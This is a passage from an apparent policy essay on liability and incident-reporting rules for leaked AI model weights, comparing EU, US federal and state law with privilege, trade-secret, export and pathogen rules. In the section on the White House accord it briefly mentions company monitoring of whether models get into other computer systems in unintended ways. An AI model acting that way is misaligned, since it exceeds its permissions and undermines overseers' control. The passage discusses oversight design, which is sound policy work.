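The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The European Commission withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) explains that incidents involving AI agents have since renewed the debate, including about harm during testing. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were split in October 2026 over whether to bring liability rules back. One Green member of the European Parliament argued for the rules by pointing out that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in a house.

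For leaked models, the argument for going further and reversing the burden runs as follows:

1. After a leak, the holder has nearly all the evidence about its precautions.
2. The holder chose those precautions and decided how many people would get copies.
3. The holder may gain from the leak, so it may have too little reason to prevent one.
4. Therefore, once a claimant shows that a leaked model harmed them, the holder should have to pay unless it proves that it took reasonable care.

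The main objections to holding companies responsible for harm after their models get out are that it would punish victims of theft and discourage companies from sharing models with researchers. Each objection is stronger against some premises of the argument than others.

The strongest premise is that **the company has the evidence**. Only the company has its access logs, its vetting records and its staff's warnings. It may object that thieves deleted the logs, but it would only have to show how it protected the model before the theft, not who the thieves were. It could keep copies of those records elsewhere.

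Forcing the company to disclose its evidence might be enough when it has records it would prefer to hide. Under the product liability directive, a claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Lawmakers wrote in the preamble that they wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof. But disclosure works badly when the company never kept records, and a company that wants to be able to deny a leak has a reason not to keep them.

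Record-keeping also costs money, which would burden a university laboratory more than a large developer. A standard set of precautions would help. Under the GDPR, an organisation can use an approved code of conduct or certificate to help show that it complies. A similar code for model weights could specify which records a small laboratory should keep, though a court should still check that the laboratory followed it.

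The developer chooses how many copies of a model to share and the conditions for getting one, but it has less control over what happens to those copies afterwards. If criminals break into a university's server, the university chose the passwords and handled the security updates. The fairest rule is to make each organisation prove that it took care of what it controlled. The developer would have to show that it chose the university sensibly, and the university would have to show that it guarded its copy.

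Universities might then refuse to accept weights, which would stop the research that needs a full copy. To limit this, the rule could apply only to a holder that has given out more than a fixed number of copies, say 100. Small collaborations would then stay under the ordinary rule, and the programme with 2,000 researchers would still be covered.

**The holder may gain from the leak.** This is the weakest premise, because a company whose paid product is stolen will usually lose money. A company that does expect to benefit from a leak will spend less on stopping one, but the argument does not need this premise. The Bulgarian tax agency had nothing to gain from the attack, and the European court still made it prove that its security was appropriate. Leaving out the premise also avoids implying that a company wanted the leak if it fails to prove that it took care, since it may simply have kept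 poor records.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on how often each rule would give the wrong result. Suppose claimants can prove carelessness against a third of careless holders, and 90% of careful holders can prove they took care. If carelessness caused 60 of 100 leaks, the ordinary rule would let 40 careless holders escape liability, while the reversed rule would make 4 careful ones pay. If carelessness caused 10 of the leaks, about 7 careless holders would escape liability under the ordinary rule, but 9 careful ones would pay under the reversed rule.

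With these invented figures, and treating both kinds of error as equally bad, reversing the burden leads to fewer errors if more than about 13% of leaks are due to carelessness. If only half of careful holders could prove their care, the threshold would rise to about 43%. The objection about victims of theft is therefore serious if care is hard to prove. Lawmakers can answer much of it by telling holders in advance what they will have to prove.

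A limited reversal of the burden of proof is easier to defend than a general one. It would apply only to holders that give out many copies, require them to prove reasonable care, not perfect security, and excuse those whose precautions could not have prevented the leak. The teacher would still have to prove that the criminal had used this particular model. Malicious software rarely shows which model wrote it, and the company's records may not help. The product liability directive partly solves this in complex cases, where a claimant who faces excessive difficulty need only show that the causal link is likely. A law on leaked models could adopt the same test.

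## How rules separate intended from unintended release

Courts can compensate the teacher only after the harm. Governments can write rules that apply to every leak, even if nobody sues. To do so, they need a way to tell an official release from a leak, and a planned leak from a theft. Lawmakers have faced the same difficulty with privileged documents, trade secrets, exported technology and dangerous germs.

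### Five tests

A rule can depend on what the holder wanted, what it formally authorised, how carefully it guarded the model, whether the model got out, or how the holder behaved afterwards.

| Test | Evidence needed | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Internal messages, witnesses | Put nothing in writing, or keep control loose and wait |
| Formal authorisation | Signed approvals, licences, announcements | Approve a small programme and expect it to leak |
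| Precautions | Vetting records, access logs, security tests | Adopt impressive measures that leave the likeliest route open |
| The event | A copy that matches the holder's file | Avoid looking for copies |
| Later conduct | Dated reports, warnings and takedown notices | Put off "discovering" the leak, or send notices for show |

The release itself is usually the easiest part to prove. Soon after LLaMA leaked, a researcher compared the leaked files with Meta's and found that they matched. More than three years later, nobody has shown whether Meta's leaders wanted the leak.

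Formal authorisation is easy to check, but a company planning a deniable release will avoid giving it. A rule that covers only authorised releases therefore misses the worst case. A rule that relies on official acknowledgement has the same weakness, because the company can withhold it.

An investigator can judge precautions and later conduct from records, without knowing what anyone wanted. But a company can prepare for these tests too. It could encrypt the file and make every researcher sign a strict agreement, yet send the decryption key to anyone who applies. It would then have a long list of precautions but lack the one that mattered, screening applicants.

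### Accidental disclosure in lawsuits

In an American lawsuit, each side must give the other its relevant documents but can withhold privileged ones, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. Someone sorting through a million emails will occasionally hand over a privileged one by mistake. If the court rules that this mistake waived the privilege, the other side can use the email. Congress enacted Federal Rule of Evidence 502 in 2008 partly to reduce that risk and the cost of guarding against it, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska (2010) explained in a guide for lawyers.

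Part (b) of the rule combines three of the five tests. The holder keeps its privilege if the disclosure was "inadvertent" and if the holder both "took reasonable steps to prevent disclosure" and "promptly took reasonable steps to rectify the error", according to the wording in the law firm Sidley's summary of a 2023 Ohio case.

The holder has to establish all three. In *U.S. Home Corporation v. Settlers Crossing, L.L.C. et al* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland recounts one judge's ruling that the plaintiffs had waived privilege for all but one of the disputed documents. He found that some of the disclosures were not inadvertent and that the plaintiffs had not taken all reasonable steps to prevent them.

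Courts want concrete evidence of care. According to the law firm Foley, courts may consider how many lawyers reviewed the documents and for how many hours, what software they used and how much material they had to check. The blog eDiscovery Law describes a defendant that relied on unsworn statements about its precautions and failed to keep an email out of the case.

A holder can also keep legal privilege after a contractor's mistake. In *Olem Shoe Corp. v. Washington Shoe Co.* (2010), a copying firm sent privileged papers to the other side. According to eDiscovery Law, the court found no waiver because the lawyers had given the firm clear instructions, marked the papers as privileged and acted promptly once they knew of the mistake.

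Most courts measure a holder's delay from when it learns of the mistake, according to McGuireWoods' *Can the Flu Affect a Waiver Analysis*. But a holder can't gain time by being slow to notice. In *Mycone Dental Supply v. Creative Nail Design* (2013), a company asked for its letters back 49 days after one of them had come up at a deposition (pretrial questioning of a witness). The court ruled that this was too late and that the company should have recognised the letter when it saw it, according to eDiscovery Law.

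Under a similar rule for AI models, the company that gave weights to 2,000 researchers would have to prove that it had chosen them carefully and told them how to store the file. It would also have to act within days of the leak. Acting quickly would achieve less than it does in a lawsuit, where a judge knows which lawyer has the privileged email and can order its return. Nobody knows who has downloaded a leaked model, so the company could correct the error only by warning people, closing the route through which the weights leaked and slowing their spread.

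Rule 502(b) also works because the holder risks losing something it wants to keep. That risk would not deter a company that secretly wants its model to spread.

### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law also depends on precautions. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people don't know it. An early print of New York's AI safety bill, published by the New York State Senate, defined a trade secret almost identically.

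Trade secret law does not require perfect security, but a company that sent its weights to anyone with a working email address might be unable to sue the leaker under it. The company could still sue for breach of the licence, and perhaps for copyright infringement.

To keep its legal protection, a company that denies responsibility must show that it guarded the model closely. But the more closely it guarded the model, the stranger a leak within a week looks. A company that has given up the protection can admit that its control was loose and doesn't have to explain anything.

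Even a careful owner can lose a trade secret once enough people know it. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeal court refused to uphold an order against a man who had republished a program for unlocking DVDs. The program had spread so widely online that its contents were no longer secret, even if someone had originally obtained them improperly. Once a secret has spread that widely, the owner's precautions no longer help against people who merely pass the file on.

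### Export controls

The US export rules generally do not cover "published" technology or software, which they define as available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example on a website that anyone can visit. The definition depends mostly on whether people can get the material, not on why somebody put it there. This makes sense, since requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download protects very little.

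In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models for the first time. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and exempted those with published weights. In May, two days before most companies had to comply, the bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

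The short-lived control left open the difficult question of whether leaked weights counted as published. If they did, a company that could not get a licence to sell its model abroad might benefit from a leak, because the restriction would disappear. The bureau could have argued that the company's licence to researchers still forbade them to pass the file on, so the weights were not available without restrictions. In the hypothetical, that argument would depend on what the 2,000 researchers had signed and whether their promises bound strangers who later downloaded the file.

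A future export rule could avoid the problem by treating the holder of a leaked model differently from the public. People who download the model might need no licence, but the holder would still have to explain how it leaked.

### Dangerous pathogens

Under American rules on dangerous pathogens, discovering a theft or loss triggers a laboratory's duty to report it. The rules cover select agents and toxins, a list of germs and poisons that could severely threaten health or farming, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. The laboratory must immediately tell either the CDC or APHIS, both federal agencies, and the appropriate law enforcement agencies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of theft, loss, or release* requires this "even if the select agent or toxin is subsequently recovered" or the laboratory finds out who was responsible. The Code's parallel rule for animal diseases,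 also titled *Notification of theft, loss, or release* (2007), had the same requirement.

The laboratory must also report a release, even if nobody has fallen ill. The Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3* explains that a release means a worker's exposure or an escape beyond the primary barriers of the containment area. HHS OIG, the US health department's inspector general, says a laboratory that isn't sure whether anything has happened should still send an initial notice.

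A completed form must follow within seven days. For a release covered by the plant-disease rule, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the laboratory to estimate how much got out, give the time and place, say how many people may have been exposed, and describe the hazards and its response. A similar form for AI models could require the holder to state which version got out, when and by what route, how many people had copies, what harm someone could do with the model, and what the holder had done so far in response.

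None of these reporting duties depends on whether the laboratory intended the release or was careless, so the company with 2,000 researchers would have to report the leak at once, even if blame was still in dispute. The same rules address care separately, by requiring each laboratory to have a written security plan.

The comparison is limited because a laboratory can notice a missing vial by counting, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place. A duty to report upon discovery will achieve little for AI models unless holders also have to look for leaked copies, by checking access logs and searching the places where they turn up.

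### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Under the EU AI Act, the main duties for a general-purpose model begin when its provider places it on the market. As in the product liability directive, this means first supplying it in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". Examples in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines include offering a model through an API, uploading it to a public repository for download, and copying it onto a customer's own computers.

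In all these examples the provider, or somebody acting for it, supplies the model. A thief who posts the weights is not the provider, so a theft before any official supply would not place the model on the market. The 2,000 copies are harder to classify because, as in product liability, it is disputed whether supplying them was a commercial activity. If the programme is commercial, the model was on the market from the day the first EU researcher received it, and the leak doesn't change that. If it isn't, the company may have lost control of the model before the main duties began, and may also claim the Act's research exemption.

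The guidelines also say that if a provider clearly and unequivocally excludes the EU, and another company then builds the model into a product for European customers, that company counts as the provider instead. This is fair to a developer that actually keeps its model out of Europe, but it would also benefit one that expected its model to leak and marked the file "not for use in the EU".

The EU AI Act sets stricter duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Providers must protect these models with adequate cybersecurity, and the Act's preamble lists "accidental model leakage" and "unauthorised releases" among the dangers to consider. The duty is to take precautions, so a provider can breach it without intending a leak.

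Providers must also report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to help show compliance, gives signatories up to five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Such breaches include the exfiltration of weights, meaning their transfer out of the holder's control. The limit is two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and ten days if somebody dies.

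The five-day limit would clearly apply if a thief copied the weights from the company's server, but it might not if a researcher posted an approved copy. The company could say that nobody had broken in, even though the result for the public was the same. The Commission could close this gap by listing unauthorised publication next to exfiltration, since the Code's security commitments already mention unauthorised releases.

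### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. In the text given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their exfiltration, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

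A company that finds its weights on a public network therefore does not have to report it until somebody is hurt. The teacher's stolen money and lost photographs would not require a report. By the time somebody is hurt, thousands of people may have copies, and the developer may never learn that its model was involved.

SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a wider definition, under which a theft of weights also qualifies if it damages property. But this definition only determines which employees the chapter protects (those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents) and doesn't widen the duty to report.

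The law does more to regulate precautions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that includes how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework. However, the developer chooses the standard, so it can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising little. It is also unclear whether weights are still "unreleased" when 2,000 researchers have them.

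A developer must publish a report on a new model when it deploys the model, which means making it available to anyone else. Giving others a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. In the hypothetical, the company would not have to publish a report if the researchers were testing the model, but probably would if they wanted to use it in their own work on medicine or language. Many of them would do both, so the company could describe the programme in whichever way suited it.

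SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A planned leak may violate this provision more clearly than any other. The company could lawfully say nothing to the state about the leak, but the state could penalise it for falsely telling the public that thieves had beaten its excellent security.

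### New York's RAISE Act

New York's bill began with much broader wording. In an early State Senate version, a reportable safety incident included "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a model's weights. The incident had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but the harm did not have to happen. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 kept the words "inadvertent release" and "escape", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

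Read literally, this list leaves out a release that the developer arranged. But a company that denied arranging a leak would have had to give another explanation, and because nearly every other explanation was on the list, it would have had to report the leak anyway.

The early print also defined deploying a model as making it "foreseeably available" to others. A company that could predict that one of 2,000 researchers would probably leak the file would have struggled to argue that public availability was unforeseeable. This definition, too, had an exception for developing and evaluating models.

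Little of this remained in the final law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment in March 2026. In the amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a leak or theft of weights is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, as in California. The maximum penalties fell from the early print's $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

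New York kept its reporting deadline at 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has happened or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot gain time by postponing its conclusion.

Two other features help developers that want to distance themselves from a leak. The early version of the bill would have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability under the law onto its users, while the amended law confirms that a large developer may argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. And when an outsider has modified a model, the developer's report may describe the limits of what it knows, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts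 RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This allowance is reasonable for a leaked copy, but it also helps developers that would rather not investigate.

New York could still restore some of the lost reporting requirements without a new law. The office that will receive the reports may consider additional requirements, and it could try to use this power to cover leaks that have not yet hurt anyone.

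Neither state's law would apply to another model like LLaMA, because both cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest LLaMA took about 5 × 10^23, less than a hundredth of that threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It should also hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the monitoring, and have an independent board committee receive the reports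 and make sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Administration officials have since met the companies, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

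The controls mainly concern what models do, including whether they get into other computer systems in unintended ways. None of the four layers requires a company to tell the public or a regulator about a leak. The accord could still make leaks harder to deny. If an auditor warns the board committee that 2,000 copies are too many and the company carries on, its leaders can't later claim that nobody told them. That will depend on the January standards. A company that prefers not to know could ask its auditor to examine only the models on its own servers.

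### When the company would have to report

The table shows how the reporting rules apply to the 2,000-researcher case if the company is large, the model is above every threshold, and an approved researcher posted the file.

| Rule | Nobody hurt yet | Somebody dies because of the leaked model |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Within 5 days, if the leak counts as a serious cybersecurity breach | Within 10 days |
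| California's SB 53 | No report | Within 15 days |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Within 72 hours, if the leak showed an increased risk of critical harm | Within 72 hours, on the same condition |
| RAISE Act as amended | No report | Within 72 hours |
| White House accord | Only within the company | Only within the company |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even so, a laboratory that loses a vial of anthrax and finds it the same afternoon has a stricter duty to report than an AI developer whose most capable model is on a public network.

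### What different penalties encourage

If a government penalises only intended release, it rewards companies for looking careless. In the earlier example, a model has a 5% chance of leaking under tight control and a 60% chance under loose control. A company that doesn't mind a leak saves money by choosing loose control and faces no penalty if the model gets out. A company that wants a leak can also choose loose control and avoid the penalty.

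Suppose instead that the government fines the holder €10 million for every leak, whatever the cause. Tight control saves €5.5 million in expected fines, so a company has a good reason to pay for it. But a developer that took every sensible precaution and lost its model to a foreign intelligence service would pay as much as one that arranged its own leak. It would also have a strong reason to keep quiet about any theft nobody else noticed.

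Let *R* be the fine after a company reports a leak, *S* the total penalty if it hides the leak and the regulator finds out, and *d* the chance that the regulator does find out. Reporting is cheaper only if:

*R* < *d* × *S*

If *R* is €10 million and *d* is 30%, the penalty for hiding a leak has to exceed €33 million before reporting it has the lower expected cost. If prompt reporting reduces the fine to €4 million, a penalty of €14 million is enough. If a careful holder that reports owes nothing, any penalty for hiding the leak is enough.

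Lower fines for companies that report leaks also weaken the incentive to prevent them. With a fine of €4 million, tight control saves a company only €2.2 million, so a company that spends €3 million on it would stop. A government can avoid some of this trade-off by making leaks harder to hide. If the chance of discovery rose from 30% to 60%, a €17 million penalty for silence would be enough to get companies to report even if they faced the full €10 million fine. Marked copies, outside auditors and protection for whistleblowers could all raise the chance of discovery.

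The American state penalties look small by this measure. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the revenue a developer must have to count as large. If the state had a 30% chance of finding out about an unreported incident, the developer would pay an average of $300,000 in fines for staying silent. Reporting could easily cost more than that in lawsuits and lost customers. Both states also require smaller developers of these models to report, but their penalty provisions mention only large ones.

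### A mixed rule

A better rule would use different tests for different purposes. The event would trigger duties to report and contain the leak, as in the pathogen rules, while penalties would depend on precautions and candour, rather as Rule 502(b) does for privilege. Intent would matter only when somebody could prove it. The rule might work like this:

1. When a holder has reason to believe that somebody has its weights without permission, it tells a regulator within 72 hours, whatever the cause. A fuller report follows within seven days.
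2. The holder stops giving out copies by the same route, preserves its logs, asks websites to remove the file and warns the people most at risk.
3. The regulator examines what precautions the holder took and what its staff and leaders knew.
4. A holder that took reasonable care and reported promptly pays nothing. A careless one pays a fine, which is lower if it reported promptly. One that hid the leak or lied about it pays much more, and so does one that the regulator can show wanted it.

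In the hypothetical, the company would have to report within 72 hours of learning that its weights were on a public network, whichever of the four explanations was true. If criminals had stolen the file from a well-defended university, the company could produce its vetting and storage records and owe no fine. If it had approved every applicant with a working email address, it would pay the fine for carelessness. If its security staff had warned that a leak was close to certain, the fine would be higher.

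A company that had planned the leak would have to either confess or send the regulator a dated account it knew to be false, which is a harder choice than it faces now. The regulator might never find proof that an executive wanted the leak, but it might well find a log or a witness that contradicted the account.

The mixed rule would also have required Meta to answer, in March 2023, some questions about LLaMA that remain open. Meta would not tell The Verge whether the leaked files were genuine, and the senators had to write to ask how many people it had approved. Meta would probably have received some credit for its takedown notices. Whether it owed a fine would have depended on its vetting, what it knew about the chance of a leak, and who had to prove that the precautions were adequate. The question of who had to prove this also arose with Bulgaria's tax agency.

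Unauthorised access to a hosted model, like the Mythos case, needs a lighter version of the rule. The holder would have to report the access and shut the intruders out, but not search the internet for copies.

### Objections to the mixed rule

Developers can lawfully publish their models' weights, so a large fine for an accidental leak makes little sense if the leaked model is no more dangerous than ones that anybody can already download. The rule should therefore excuse a holder whose model had already passed the tests for public release. Fines still make sense for other models, because nobody has checked whether the public can safely have them. A developer that secretly wanted its model to spread would then do better to test it and publish it openly.

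Companies may also report every odd download, so the regulator may miss the serious cases among them. Pathogen laboratories already have to report when they are unsure, but they handle a short list of agents. A rule for AI could likewise cover only the most capable models. Few companies train these, and most of those companies would have few leaks to report.

Reports may also help a leak spread, because people who hear that a powerful model is on a file-sharing network go looking for it. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries. Confidentiality makes sense in the first few days, while websites are removing copies, but it shouldn't last indefinitely. Because there are so few developers, a summary that hides which company lost its model may have to leave out nearly everything useful. The regulator could publish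 the main facts after a fixed period, say 90 days, and warn people at risk sooner.

A company has to report only what it has reason to believe, so it might respond to the rule by not looking for leaks. New York's clock and the *Mycone* decision cover a company that sees the evidence but is slow to conclude that a leak happened, but not one that never collects the evidence. The regulator would have to treat searching for leaks as one of the reasonable precautions. A company that kept no logs would then find it hard to avoid a fine after an outsider found the leak.

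A company that planned a leak carefully enough would pass every test. It would vet its researchers, mark its copies, persuade one trusted person to post the file, and report the leak within the hour. The mixed rule would clear the company unless an investigator found proof of the plan. But the company would have to pay for real security and trust its accomplice to keep quiet, and it could not blame the leak on any of thousands of other people with access. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, the company wanted 67% of leaks under tight control and 14% under loose control. This suggests that a regulator should not close a case early just because the company's precautions were excellent.
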